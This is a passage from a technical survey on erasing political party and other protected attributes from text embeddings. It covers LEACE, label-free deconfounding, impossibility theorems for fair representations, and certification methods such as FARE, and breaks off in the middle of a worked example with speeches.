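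The results for later years probably reflect a change in politics. The method finds whatever divides the forums most, and Hofmann and colleagues suggest that after 2016 this was support for Donald Trump more than left versus right. In those years, the subspace separated a forum of Trump's supporters from one of his opponents. A subspace fitted to the main conflict of one period may leave other political differences in the remainder.

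### Removing the source to compare the substance

Researchers also split vectors for the opposite purpose, to keep the content and discard where a text came from. Fan and colleagues use LEACE to delete the part of a vector that reveals the source. Suppose the first number in a vector records the subject, 1 for immigration and −1 for taxes, and the second records the source, 2 for a bill and −2 for a tweet. The dot product measures how similar two texts are:

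| Pair of texts | Vectors | Similarity | Similarity without the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill and tweet, both on immigration | (1, 2) and (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Bill on immigration and bill on taxes | (1, 2) and (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

When the source is included, the immigration bill looks more like a tax bill than like a tweet about immigration. Deleting the second number, which encodes the source, makes the bill look more like the tweet.

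Fan and colleagues ran their experiments on collections other than the bills and tweets, including one of congressional bills, executive orders and newspaper articles that human coders had sorted into 21 policy areas. They clustered the texts and measured purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common policy area in their cluster. Erasing the source raised purity for all ten encoders. With the small encoder MiniLM, it rose from 0.269 to 0.411.

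In another test, the encoder had to find the summary of the same court case in a different language or from a different publisher. For Swiss cases in German and Italian, E5-large ranked the right summary first 17.5 percent of the time before the language was erased and 82.6 percent afterwards. For American cases, matching LexisNexis summaries with Wikipedia articles, E5-small's rate rose from 17.6 to 35.3 percent. When Fan and colleagues applied erasers fitted on two of these collections to unrelated search tasks, the results did not get worse.

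Erasure didn't help with English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which had only a handful of articles. Erasing the identity of each member of Congress might fail for the same reason. Erasing whether a text is a bill or a tweet also doesn't remove party. If Democrats and Republicans write bills and tweets in similar proportions, the difference between the average bill and the average tweet contains little information about party, so an attacker could still find party in the erased vectors.

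### Erasing a source that nobody labelled

Fan and colleagues also found that erasure helped most when the vectors varied strongly along a single direction. Across their court and news datasets, the share of variance along that direction correlated at 0.79 with the improvement in retrieval. The direction often separated the languages or sources, so it might be possible to find without labels.

Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, tried three ways of removing confounding from document vectors without labels. The simplest deletes the direction along which the vectors vary most. The second sorts the vectors into clusters and runs LEACE with the clusters in place of labels. The third runs LEACE on 32 directions that a sparse autoencoder learned from the vectors. Kiepura and colleagues compared all three with LEACE fitted on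 the true labels.

The table shows results on new documents for E5-small. The Swiss cases came in three languages, and the American cases from three publishers. Retrieval is the percentage of searches in which the matching text was among the first ten results. The other columns give the AUROC of attackers trying to identify the language or publisher:

| Eraser | Swiss, linear | Swiss, neural | Swiss, retrieval | American, linear | American, neural | American, retrieval |
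|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.999 | 49.2 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 62.6 |
| Largest direction | 0.906 | 0.997 | 89.7 | 0.882 | 0.979 | 72.1 |
| Clusters | 0.577 | 0.924 | 96.9 | 0.699 | 0.905 | 78.7 |
| Learned directions | 0.615 | 0.838 | 91.6 | 0.727 | 0.803 | 77.0 |
| True labels | 0.577 | 0.923 | 96.9 | 0.615 | 0.880 | 80.0 |

On the Swiss cases, erasure using clusters worked as well as erasure using the true labels because the clusters matched the languages almost exactly. A neural attacker could still identify the language afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.92. Search ranks texts by the angle between their vectors, and a large average difference between languages can dominate that ranking. After the eraser removes that difference, the remaining signal may be too small or irregular to affect the search results but still enough for a neural network to identify the language. Better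 retrieval is therefore not evidence that the vectors no longer encode the source.

The neural attacker recovered the least with the learned directions, but this may be because the eraser changed 32 dimensions instead of one or two. When Kiepura and colleagues deleted enough of the largest directions to change the vectors by the same amount, linear leakage was even lower. Removing more also makes the vectors less useful. With the learned directions, performance on unrelated legal searches fell slightly. On the policy documents, the linear attacker's AUROC was 0.713, compared with 0.879 with clusters, but topic purity was also lower, at 0.263 compared with 0.320.

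Success also depended on the encoder. When Kiepura and colleagues used MiniLM for the American cases, the clusters were almost unrelated to the publishers. A linear attacker then had an AUROC of 0.950 after erasure with clusters, compared with 0.611 after erasure with the true labels. Someone without labels could not directly detect this failure.

Kiepura and colleagues tested only language and source. Party would probably be harder to find without labels, because it seldom accounts for the largest differences between texts. In the speeches Chen and colleagues studied, the two parties' centres were only 0.004 apart along the main direction of the original vectors, and 0.02 apart in the position vectors, after the model had filtered out the context. A cluster of congressional speeches is more likely to correspond to a subject than to a party, so an eraser fitted on clusters could delete the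 subject and leave much of the party signal.

### Decomposition, adversarial training and erasure

The methods differ in what they keep, what they assume and how researchers have tested them for party or protected attributes:

| Method | What it keeps | Main assumptions | Tests for the unwanted signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context and position vectors | Both parts, which together approximate the document | Neutral seed words, few themes, two political camps | Ratings of nearby words and one angle |
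| Ideological subspace | Both parts, without loss | Forums that share users have similar politics | Logistic regression on the remainder |
| Adversarial training | What the task needs | The adversary is as good as any later attacker | New attackers, which mostly recovered part of the attribute |
| LEACE | As much of the vector as equal group means allow | Correct labels, and new texts from the same population | Linear attackers, and nonlinear ones that recovered much of the attribute |

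A decomposition helps research because it keeps the ideological part for separate study instead of destroying it. But anyone who receives both parts can recombine them, so someone who wants to hide party affiliation would have to release only the context vector. That vector has no guarantee comparable to the equal-means theorem for LEACE.

Developers could add an adversary to the training of the context branch, or run LEACE on its output. But if the parties discuss different subjects, as in the example with health and military speeches, either method would also remove some information about the subject, which the context vector is meant to hold. A more realistic aim is to hide party among speeches on the same theme, which means preventing conditional leakage with the theme as the task label. To test this, an auditor would have to train a separate attacker on the speeches about each theme,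 such as guns or taxes, using theme labels that don't come from the model.

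## What theorems say about removing an attribute and keeping the text useful

Suppose a company wants to sell vectors of 200 speeches about a gun law, one by each of 100 members of party A and 100 members of party B. Customers should be able to tell a speaker's stance from the vectors, but not the speaker's party. In party A, 90 members support the law and 10 oppose it. In party B, 10 support it and 90 oppose it.

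The stance alone gives most of the party signal away. If we draw one member of each party at random, the chance that only the member of party A supports the law is 81 percent, and the chance that both have the same stance is 18 percent. Counting ties as half, the stance ranks the two correctly with an AUROC of 0.9. He and colleagues give the general formula for a yes-or-no label:

AUROC = ½ + ½ |β|

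where β is the difference between the groups' rates of the label, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A vector that conveys the stance faithfully therefore can't be free of party signal, whatever method produced it. Several theorems work out what the company can still achieve. They rest on different premises, and some of them forbid less than their titles suggest.

### Accuracy when party is hidden

In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon prove that if a classifier predicts a yes-or-no label and satisfies demographic parity, meaning it predicts yes at the same rate for two groups, its error rates on those groups add up to at least |β|. Here β is the difference between the groups' actual rates of yes labels. The bound applies to every classifier that sees only vectors independent of the group, because any such classifier satisfies demographic parity.

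Suppose the classifier answers "supports" for a share s of each party. The true share is 0.9 in party A, so the classifier must be wrong about at least |0.9 − s| of its members. The true share is 0.1 in party B, so it must be wrong about at least |s − 0.1| of them. These two error rates add up to at least 0.8 for any s, so if the parties are of equal size, accuracy is at most 60 percent.

An encoder can reach this limit if the speeches reveal both party and stance. Suppose its vector is a single digit, distributed as follows:

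| | Supporters with digit 1 | Opponents with digit 1 | All members with digit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 50 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 50 of 100 |
| Party B | 10 of 10 | 40 of 90 | 50 of 100 |

The digit is independent of party. A customer who reads 1 as support and 0 as opposition is correct for 60 members of each party.

The theorem sets a minimum for the sum of the two parties' error rates, so overall accuracy can still be high when one party is small. If party A had 900 members and party B had 100, a classifier could predict "supports" for 90 percent of each party and be right about everyone in party A but wrong about 80 members of party B. Its overall accuracy would be 92 percent.

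If the vectors leak a little, the limit relaxes. With d for the total variation distance between the groups' vectors, Zhao and Gordon prove that the error rates add up to at least |β| − d. For the gun law this gives:

| Distance d | Best attacker on party | Highest possible accuracy on stance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 100% |

Each extra point of accuracy on stance costs at least one point of leakage.

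Real systems usually do worse than the theorem requires. Zhao and Gordon trained networks to predict from 1994 US census data whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0 percent of the men and 11.3 percent of the women. They used an adversary to hide gender:

| Weight of the adversary | Sum of the two error rates | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.275 | 0.189 |
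| 1 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

With the largest weight, the theorem's lower bound on the sum of the error rates is 0.169, less than half the measured sum. Most of the gain in parity came with little increase in error, but the last step raised the errors a lot for almost no further gain. The theorem does not imply that increase, so it came from the training.

Zhao and Gordon also prove that hiding the attribute brings the groups' error rates closer together if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same in both groups. The effect was weak in this experiment, where the difference between the error rates was 0.115 without an adversary and 0.112 with the strongest one.

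### How much information can survive

An encoder may have to serve tasks that nobody has named yet. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, therefore ask how much information about the original vector X can survive in an erased vector Z that is independent of the attribute A. Their main premises are that the eraser sees only X, that there are finitely many possible vectors, and that no vector occurs in more than one group. The answer is

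I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

with I and H as in the theorem of Simai and colleagues. To derive it, they start from an identity:

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A) − I(Z; A | X)

The first term on the right is zero because the erasure is perfect, and the last is zero because the eraser takes only X as input. The middle term cannot exceed H(X | A).

Suppose the original vector of a speech records only party and stance. It then holds about 1.47 bits, of which 1 bit is the party, so an eraser that removes all party information can keep at most 0.47 bits. If an eraser keeps more than that, some party information remains. For example, an eraser that keeps 1 bit about the original vector leaves at least 0.53 bits of party information.

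An eraser can reach the bound when the groups' distributions are permutations of each other, meaning that each group has the same list of frequencies but attaches them to different vectors. The gun law example meets this condition because 90 percent of party A supports the law and 90 percent of party B opposes it. The eraser can output 1 for supporters in party A and opponents in party B, and 0 for everyone else, which records whether each member agrees with their own party's majority. The output is 1 for 90 percent of each party, so it reveals nothing about party and keeps all 0.47 bits that the bound allows.

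But the digit is useless to the company's customers because it is 1 for 90 of the 100 supporters and 90 of the 100 opponents, so it reveals nothing about stance. The encoder that allowed 60 percent accuracy keeps only about 0.11 bits. The bound includes information of every kind, so an eraser that maximises the total may discard the part someone needs.

When the distributions are not permutations of each other, perfect erasure is still possible, but the eraser has to map some vectors at random and loses more information. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues have no method guaranteed to find the best such map. Their eraser reached the bound on artificial data whose groups had matching distributions. On word vectors and OpenAI's embeddings of online comments, they had to estimate the distributions first, so perfect erasure was no longer guaranteed. Their method still leaked less than earlier ones.

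### Hiding party overall exposes it among people with the same stance

The company might hope for vectors that are independent of party, help customers identify stance, and reveal nothing more about party once the stance is known (no conditional leakage). He et al. prove that no vectors can meet all three conditions whenever the label (here, stance) and the attribute (party) are associated.

Suppose there is no conditional leakage. Supporters then have the same distribution of vectors in both parties, and so do opponents. Party A's distribution is 90 percent the supporters' and 10 percent the opponents', while party B's is the reverse. For any vector v, subtracting one from the other gives

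P(v | party A) − P(v | party B) = 0.8 × [P(v | supporter) − P(v | opponent)]

If the vectors are also independent of party, the left side is zero for every v. The bracket must then be zero too, so the vectors contain no information about stance. Any two of the three properties are compatible:

| Vector | Independent of party | No conditional leakage | Informative about stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | Yes | Yes | No |
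| The stance itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| The digit that allows 60% accuracy | Yes | No | Yes |

The leak in the last row is severe because a supporter whose digit is 0 must belong to party A, and an opponent whose digit is 1 must belong to party B. Legislators' votes are often public, so an attacker may well know the stance.

Linear erasure runs into the same conflict with averages in place of whole distributions. Suppose a linear score computed from the vectors averages 1 for supporters and 0 for opponents in both parties. LEACE has to close the gap of 0.8 between the party averages. In the simplest case, it shifts the two parties towards each other:

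| | Supporters | Opponents | Party average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A before | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Party B before | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Party A after | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Party B after | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Party B now scores 0.8 higher than party A on average, both among supporters and among opponents. A linear attacker who knows the stance can use this difference. SPLINCE, which preserves the covariance with the task label, cannot avoid this difference either.

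The shift also harms the task because party A's supporters and party B's opponents, the two largest groups, now average 0.6 and 0.4 and are hard to tell apart. He and colleagues derive the size of this loss for normally distributed scores with equal variance. If the score ranked supporters above opponents with an AUROC of 0.95 before erasure, the AUROC for pairs from these two groups would fall to 0.63. Such pairs make up 81 percent of all comparisons, so the overall AUROC would fall to about 0.69. The calculation applies to customers who use linear classifiers. Nonlinear classifiers may still recover the stance, but they may also let an attacker recover the party.

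When the label and the attribute are not associated, the three properties are compatible, but a badly chosen vector can still leak the attribute. He and colleagues illustrate this with the exclusive-or function, which also underlies the earlier example of a digit that reveals a person's gender only to someone who knows whether the person is qualified. This leak is avoidable, because a digit that recorded only the qualification would reveal nothing about gender.

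### Erasing separately within each label

If customers are allowed to know the stance, hiding what the stance itself reveals about party wastes accuracy. He and colleagues therefore propose task-conditional LEACE, which removes the difference between the groups' means among supporters and, separately, among opponents. The formula resembles that of LEACE:

r(x) = x − W⁺ Q_c W (x − μ)

The symbols μ, W and W⁺ mean the same as in LEACE. Q_c projects onto the directions in which the groups' whitened means differ within a label class. There are at most two such directions for a yes-or-no label, whereas ordinary LEACE removes at most one. Fitting the map requires every example's label and group, but applying it requires neither.

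On the fitting data, no linear predictor trained within one label class can then predict the attribute better than a constant guess. Across all classes, the vectors still reveal the attribute to the extent that they reveal the label, so by design a linear probe for party on all the speeches would succeed.

He and colleagues tested the method on images, not text. The theorems hold for vectors of any origin, but the sizes of the effects may differ for text. One test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, with a collapsed lung as the task and a chest tube as the attribute. The association resembled that of the gun law. About 88 percent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of the others, and the diagnosis alone gave an AUROC of 0.886 for the tube. The table shows AUROCs on new patients for RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays:

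| | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the attacker with only the vector did worse than someone who knew only the diagnosis, but the second row shows that the vectors still revealed information beyond the diagnosis. Without conditional leakage, no attacker can do better than the diagnosis alone allows, so a score above 0.886 would have proved a leak, while a lower score does not establish whether there was one.

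Task-conditional LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear classifier's loss. Its conditional leakage was almost the same as LEACE's and no lower, although its guarantee concerns that leakage. Only about 100 of the fitting images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, too few to estimate one of the two directions well. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same vectors they then attacked, a linear attacker within each diagnosis scored 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after the conditional version. These data therefore show the conflict the theorem predicts, but sampling error hid the benefit on new patients.

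Subtracting too much can make the attribute easier to recover. An earlier proposal for X-ray vectors subtracts the overall difference between the groups from each patient's vector. Part of that difference is due to the diagnosis, so subtracting all of it creates a difference between the groups among patients with the same diagnosis, where there may have been none. In the tests, this method raised the neural attacker's AUROC within diagnoses by 0.066 to 0.142, depending on the encoder.

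The other test used photographs of celebrities and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with |β| from 0 to 0.684. LEACE left 91.5 to 97.3 percent of the conditional leakage, measured as AUROC above 0.5. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, the conditional version avoided about two thirds of the linear loss that came from comparing people who differ in the sensitive attribute. It made almost no difference in the middle third and was slightly worse in the weakest. Its average advantage over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so one of the hypotheses He and colleagues had set in advance failed.

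On the same photographs, the formula predicted this part of LEACE's loss to within about 0.003 on average, using only measurements from before erasure. A company could therefore estimate this loss before hiding political party.

### Uncertain labels and unnamed attributes

A company may want to promise more: that its vectors reveal the speaker's stance and nothing else about the speaker. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) examine this promise in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*. They compare an attacker who knows the label and the vector with one who knows only the label, and define the gain for an attribute as the first attacker's accuracy in guessing it divided by the second's. They measure the vector's utility as the accuracy of predicting the label from the vector divided by the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

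Their central premise is that every text has a nonzero chance of having each label, which is realistic when annotators disagree or make mistakes. Under this premise, the largest gain over all possible attributes is at least as large as the utility.

A useful vector has to distinguish between texts, and a label that can't be predicted with certainty from the text cannot account for all the differences, so the vector also reveals something else. Suppose half of the speeches mention schools and the other half mention hunting instead, and 90 percent of the school speeches and 10 percent of the hunting speeches support the gun law. A vector that records which word occurs predicts the stance with 90 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so its utility, the ratio of the two, is 1.8. Now suppose equal numbers of supporters come from each of ten towns, and all the supporters who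 mention hunting come from the same town. Someone who knows only that a speaker supports the law can guess the town correctly 10 percent of the time. With the vector, this rises to 20 percent. If the opponents' towns follow the same pattern, the gain across all speakers is a factor of 2, which is larger than the utility.

The ratio can make a small leak look large. If the word predicted the stance with 99 percent accuracy, the same construction would need 100 towns, and the ratio would still be 2 even though the attacker's accuracy would rise only from 1 to 2 percent.

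The theorem does not apply if the text determines the label. In that case, a vector that contains only the stance reveals nothing beyond the stance, as Stadler and colleagues also prove.

The main experiment used 13,143 photographs of faces with labels such as "smiling" and "oval face". For every task, at least one other attribute had a gain larger than the model's utility. Using gradient reversal to hide the attribute that had leaked most reduced its leakage, but another attribute always had a gain above the utility.

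This theorem does not settle whether a particular attribute can be removed, because it covers every attribute anyone could define, including contrived ones such as the towns, and does not identify which one leaks. It does not rule out hiding party alone, since the unavoidable leak may concern something else. Stadler and colleagues accept that hiding a single attribute is sometimes possible, and suggest limiting the set of attributes as future work. For one named attribute, the relevant limits depend on its association with the label. The theorem does rule out a general promise that useful vectors carry no sensitive information. Evidence that party is absent does not show that religion or home town is absent.

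### New populations and new tasks

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that only a constant representation can guarantee demographic parity in every population. This is consistent with the total variation bound, which applies to one fixed population.

Suppose the company in the gun-law example uses the encoder whose digit hid party in a state where half of each party supports the law. The encoder still gives a 1 to 50 of every 90 party A members who support the law, and its other rates also stay the same. The digit is now 1 for 28 percent of party A and 72 percent of party B, so the total variation distance rises from 0 to 0.44 and the best attacker has a balanced accuracy of 72 percent.

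The theorem concerns the worst-case population, but a small change in the population does limited damage. If the distribution of vectors in each party moves by at most 0.05, then by the triangle inequality the distance between the parties grows by at most 0.1. Lechner and colleagues agree that demographic parity is achievable when the designer knows the population. They doubt that designers often do, since a university's applicants, for example, differ between programmes and years.

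Even in a fixed population, equalized odds is harder to guarantee for several tasks. Lechner and colleagues consider two labels that are neither identical nor exact opposites, at least one of which is more common in one group. They prove that no representation can allow perfect prediction of both labels and also ensure that every classifier satisfies equalized odds for both. Suppose the second label is support for a highway bill, which half of each party supports regardless of their view on guns. If customers can read both stances from the representation, a customer can use the stance on guns to "predict" the stance on highways. Among supporters of the highway bill, that classifier predicts support for 90 percent of party A and 10 percent of party B.

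In *Fair Representation*, Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) prove upper limits on seven measures of unfairness, including violations of equalized odds, for unknown tasks if the population stays the same. The limits are tight when the groups' vectors are nearly indistinguishable and predict the task label well. The highway example does not contradict this, because vectors that reveal the stance on guns have a distance of at least 0.8 between the parties. Unfair decisions remain possible for tasks that the vectors predict badly. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli consider this a minor problem because few people would use inaccurate predictions, but someone who wants to discriminate may not care about accuracy.

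### What is impossible and what is costly

None of these theorems forbids a useful vector that carries no party signal. They forbid more ambitious combinations, and each leaves a weaker aim within reach:

| Aim | When it is impossible | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Hide party and predict stance perfectly | The parties' rates of support differ | Less accurate predictions |
| Hide party overall and among people with the same stance, while informing about stance | The parties' rates of support differ | Either kind of hiding alone |
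| Reveal nothing beyond the stance about any attribute | No text settles the stance with certainty | Hiding named attributes |
| Guarantee demographic parity in every population | The vector is not constant | A bound for one population |
| Guarantee equalized odds for two perfectly predictable tasks | The labels are neither the same nor opposites, and at least one is more common in one group | A guarantee for one task |

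The accuracy lost by hiding party depends mainly on how strongly party is associated with the label. If 55 percent of party A and 45 percent of party B supported the gun law, vectors independent of party could still allow 95 percent accuracy on stance, compared with 60 percent in the original example. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) points to applications where perfect secrecy leaves no useful information, while permitting a small leak brings a significant gain.

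Much of the loss of accuracy also depends on which fairness criterion is chosen. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that requiring equal error rates, unlike requiring demographic parity, allows a perfect predictor even when the groups' base rates differ. If the company may reveal the stance and the speeches state it clearly, it can release the stance alone. Customers then get perfect accuracy for both parties, and the vectors have no conditional leakage, meaning they reveal nothing about party beyond what the stance reveals. However, an attacker can still use the stance to guess the party correctly 90 percent of the time.

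## Certificates computed from finite samples

The theorems describe whole populations, but a company that wants to release text vectors can test only a sample. From that sample, it needs to compute an upper bound on how well any recipient could infer the political or protected attribute from the vectors. Jovanović and colleagues computed such a bound for tabular data by using an encoder that can output only a few different vectors. The same calculation works for text, but only if many texts share each vector.

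### The 80 percent rule and the attacker's accuracy

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) was an early attempt to certify data for every later classifier. In US law, a selection process that looks neutral can count as discrimination if its results differ widely between groups. As a rule of thumb, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sees a possible problem if the minority's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the majority's.

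Suppose a classifier selects a share β of the minority and is at or beyond this limit. It must then select at least 1.25β of the majority. An attacker can guess "majority" for everyone selected and "minority" for everyone else. This is right for 1 − β of the minority and at least 1.25β of the majority, so the attacker's balanced accuracy is at least

½ + β/8

If β is 0.4, this is 55 percent. So if no attacker can reach 55 percent, every classifier that selects at least 40 percent of the minority complies with the rule. The protection is weaker at low selection rates. An employer who hires 1 percent of the minority and 5 percent of the majority violates the rule badly, but the attacker's balanced accuracy is only 52 percent.

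To certify a dataset, Feldman and colleagues train a support vector machine to predict the protected attribute, and declare the data free of disparate impact if the classifier's balanced accuracy is below the threshold. Their proof assumes that no attacker can predict the attribute better than this classifier. They used a linear classifier in their experiments, so their test would certify the vectors in the earlier example of speeches about tax bills, even though a nonlinear attacker can recover every speaker's party from them.

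The test also does not account for sampling error. One of the datasets described 118 firefighters, and a third of them, 39 people, were set aside for testing. With a sample that small, a measured accuracy of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. In the experiments, only a few of the certified datasets led to a violation, and only by a small amount, but the experiments covered just three classifiers, and a recipient might train a different one.

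### Five requirements

Jovanović and colleagues list five requirements for a practical certificate and explain why earlier bounds do not meet them all:

| Requirement | Example of a bound that fails |
|---|---|
| It holds with high probability for the dataset at hand | A bound on average leakage over many possible datasets |
| It holds for a finite sample | A bound that needs the best possible attacker, which developers replace with a trained network |
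| It makes no assumption about the data distribution | A bound that is valid only for mixtures of bell curves |
| It covers every later classifier | A bound for one family of classifiers |
| Its value on real data is below 1 | A formula that nobody can evaluate |

The fourth requirement is stricter than some purposes need. A certificate that covers only linear classifiers can be useful if that limit is stated, but it does not protect against a recipient who uses a nonlinear one.

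Running more tests does not remove the need to name a class. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) consider tests that compare the average of a function of the data between two groups. They prove that if the groups' distributions differ but pass every test on a finite list, another test of this kind would detect the difference. Under a suitable assumption about how smooth the difference is, a longer list reduces the largest difference that could remain, but never to zero. If only k vectors are possible, however, the distributions match whenever the frequencies of k − 1 of them match.

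### Why unrestricted vectors defeat a certificate

Certificates are limited in the same way as estimates of mutual information, because two different populations can produce samples that look the same, as in the earlier example. Suppose there are a trillion equally common vectors. In the clean population, party is unrelated to the vector, so the total variation distance between the parties' vector distributions is 0. In the revealing population, each vector belongs to one randomly chosen party, so the distance is 1.

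Suppose a company draws 100,000 authors at random. The chance that any vector occurs twice is at most about 0.5 percent. If no vector repeats, the company cannot determine by any calculation which population the sample came from.

A certificate with 95 percent confidence and no assumption about the population must give a bound of 1 for the revealing population at least 95 percent of the time. Since the samples look the same, it must also give a bound of 1 for the clean population at least 94.5 percent of the time, which makes it useless for the vectors it should approve. A trillion possible vectors is not many for an encoder, because 40 numbers with two possible values each already allow more.

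Even if no attacker could learn a random table of a trillion entries, a recipient who can run the encoder doesn't have to. They can compute the vector of a published speech whose author they know, then search the released data for an exact match.

A certificate therefore needs some restriction. Developers can limit the number of possible vectors, assume something about the data, or limit the attackers.

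### How FARE computes a bound

FARE, the method of Jovanović and colleagues, limits the number of vectors its encoder can produce. The encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into k cells using a series of questions about their data, such as whether they are older than 24. Everyone in a cell gets the same vector. Training chooses questions that separate people with different outcomes while keeping the protected groups mixed in each cell.

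Let pᵢ be the share of all people who fall into cell i, aᵢ and bᵢ the shares of groups A and B within that cell, and a and b their shares of the whole population. The best possible attacker guesses, for each cell, the group in which that cell is more common. By Bayes' rule,

best balanced accuracy = Σ pᵢ · max(aᵢ / 2a, bᵢ / 2b)

A company has to estimate all these shares, so FARE uses a different part of the data for each kind:

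1. It bounds the overall shares a and b with Clopper–Pearson intervals. These are exact confidence intervals for a proportion and don't rely on a bell curve.
2. It uses the same kind of interval to find an upper limit tᵢ on the maximum in the formula for each cell.
3. It averages the limits tᵢ over the last part of the data and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a bounded quantity in a sample is likely to fall from its true value.

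Each of the three steps has a small probability of failing. In the experiments these probabilities were 0.5, 4 and 0.5 percent, so all three steps succeed with at least 95 percent confidence. If S is the resulting upper limit on balanced accuracy, no later classifier can have a demographic parity gap above 2S − 1.

One test used Health, a table of patient records, with age above or below 60 as the protected attribute. A classifier trained on FARE's vectors predicted a measure of patients' illnesses with 79.3 percent accuracy, compared with 68 percent for always guessing the more common answer. Its parity gap was 26.2 percent, below the certified bound of 39.1 percent. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on the same vectors, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had parity gaps below the bound.

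This certificate meets all five requirements, but its guarantee is weak. A recipient could still give one age group favourable decisions up to 39 percentage points more often than the other, and an attacker could predict the age group with a balanced accuracy of almost 70 percent. The study's other datasets, taken from US census surveys, were also tabular.

FARE can also certify equalized odds if the company runs it separately for each task label. For political text, this could bound how well an attacker can tell the parties apart among people with the same stance. But each calculation uses fewer examples, and on the Health dataset the bounds for equalized odds became much looser as accuracy rose.

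### Certificates that assume more

In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) keep the vectors continuous and instead assume that the density of the original data is known. A normalizing flow is a neural network that can be run backwards, so under this assumption the density of its output can be calculated exactly. They train one flow for each of two groups and bring the output densities close together. From these densities they work out the best possible attacker's guesses, estimate that attacker's accuracy on a sample and add a margin for sampling error.

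On Adult, a table of US census data, they compared the flows with three adversarial methods. The figures are accuracies in percent, and the attackers in the fourth column were larger networks or processed the vectors first:

| Method | Task | Attacker like the one in training | Other attacker | Calculated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 85.99 | 66.68 | 74.50 | None |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.90 | 50.00 | 85.18 | None |
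| LAFTR | 86.09 | 72.05 | 84.58 | None |
| Fair normalizing flows | 84.43 | – | 59.56 | 61.12 |

The flows did much better against new attackers, and the limit held for the one tested. But the limit is proven only for estimated densities of the original data. If each estimate is within a total variation distance of ε/2 of the true density, the true distance between the groups' vectors is at most ε larger than the calculated one. Balunović and colleagues say that ε is often impossible to calculate in practice, and that the effects of poor estimates are largely unexplored, particularly for data with many dimensions. Text vectors often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Choosing the right flow also requires knowing each person's group, so the method can't be used for texts by unknown authors.

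FRG, a third method, lets the user choose both the largest acceptable parity gap and the confidence level. The original version, in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023), used an upper bound on the mutual information between vector and attribute. This bound was so conservative that the vectors lost much of their usefulness. For a gap of at most 0.2 on Adult, the bound had to be below about 0.0044. For a stricter gap of 0.08, the researchers relaxed this limit to 0.32, and they acknowledge that the formal guarantee then no longer holds.

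In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the information bound with an attacker. Their method, FRG, trains the encoder and then a separate attacker on one part of the data, and measures the attacker's parity gap on another part. It releases the encoder only if the upper confidence limit for this gap is below the user's threshold. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. It does not test a second encoder on the same data, because repeated attempts would make a false pass more likely.

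The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent, that the estimates roughly follow a bell curve and that the attacker is the best possible one. The last assumption is the weakest, because in practice the attacker is an ordinary trained network. In the revealing population described above, such an attacker would score about 50 percent on new authors, and FRG would almost certainly release an encoder whose output determines everyone's party. Luo and colleagues account for the sampling error that Feldman and colleagues ignored, but they still rely on one attacker to represent all the others.

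In experiments on tabular data, the measured gap exceeded the threshold in at most 10 percent of runs, as intended. But with only 20 runs per setting, the true failure rate could have been as high as 14 percent even if no run had failed. FARE's bounds are loose, as Luo and colleagues point out, and often several times larger than the desired threshold, but FRG's smaller numbers depend on an assumption that FARE doesn't need.

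None of these teams computed a certificate for text. Their experiments used tabular data, except one on face photographs in the 2023 FRG study. Newer work on embeddings still measures leakage with probes. *FairSplit* (2026) divides a vector into a fair part and a sensitive part. On vectors from CLIP, an encoder for images and text, linear probes predicted the sensitive attribute from the fair part with balanced accuracy of 50 to 64 percent. The paper says this reduces dependence on the attribute but does not remove it entirely.

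### A worked example with speeches

FARE's calculation works for any encoder with a limited number of outputs, so a company could apply it to text by sorting text vectors into clusters and releasing only each vector's cluster. Suppose the company has a random sample of 30,000 speeches, each by a different candidate for local office, and has already defined four clusters using other speeches. It randomly divides the sample into three sets of 10,000.

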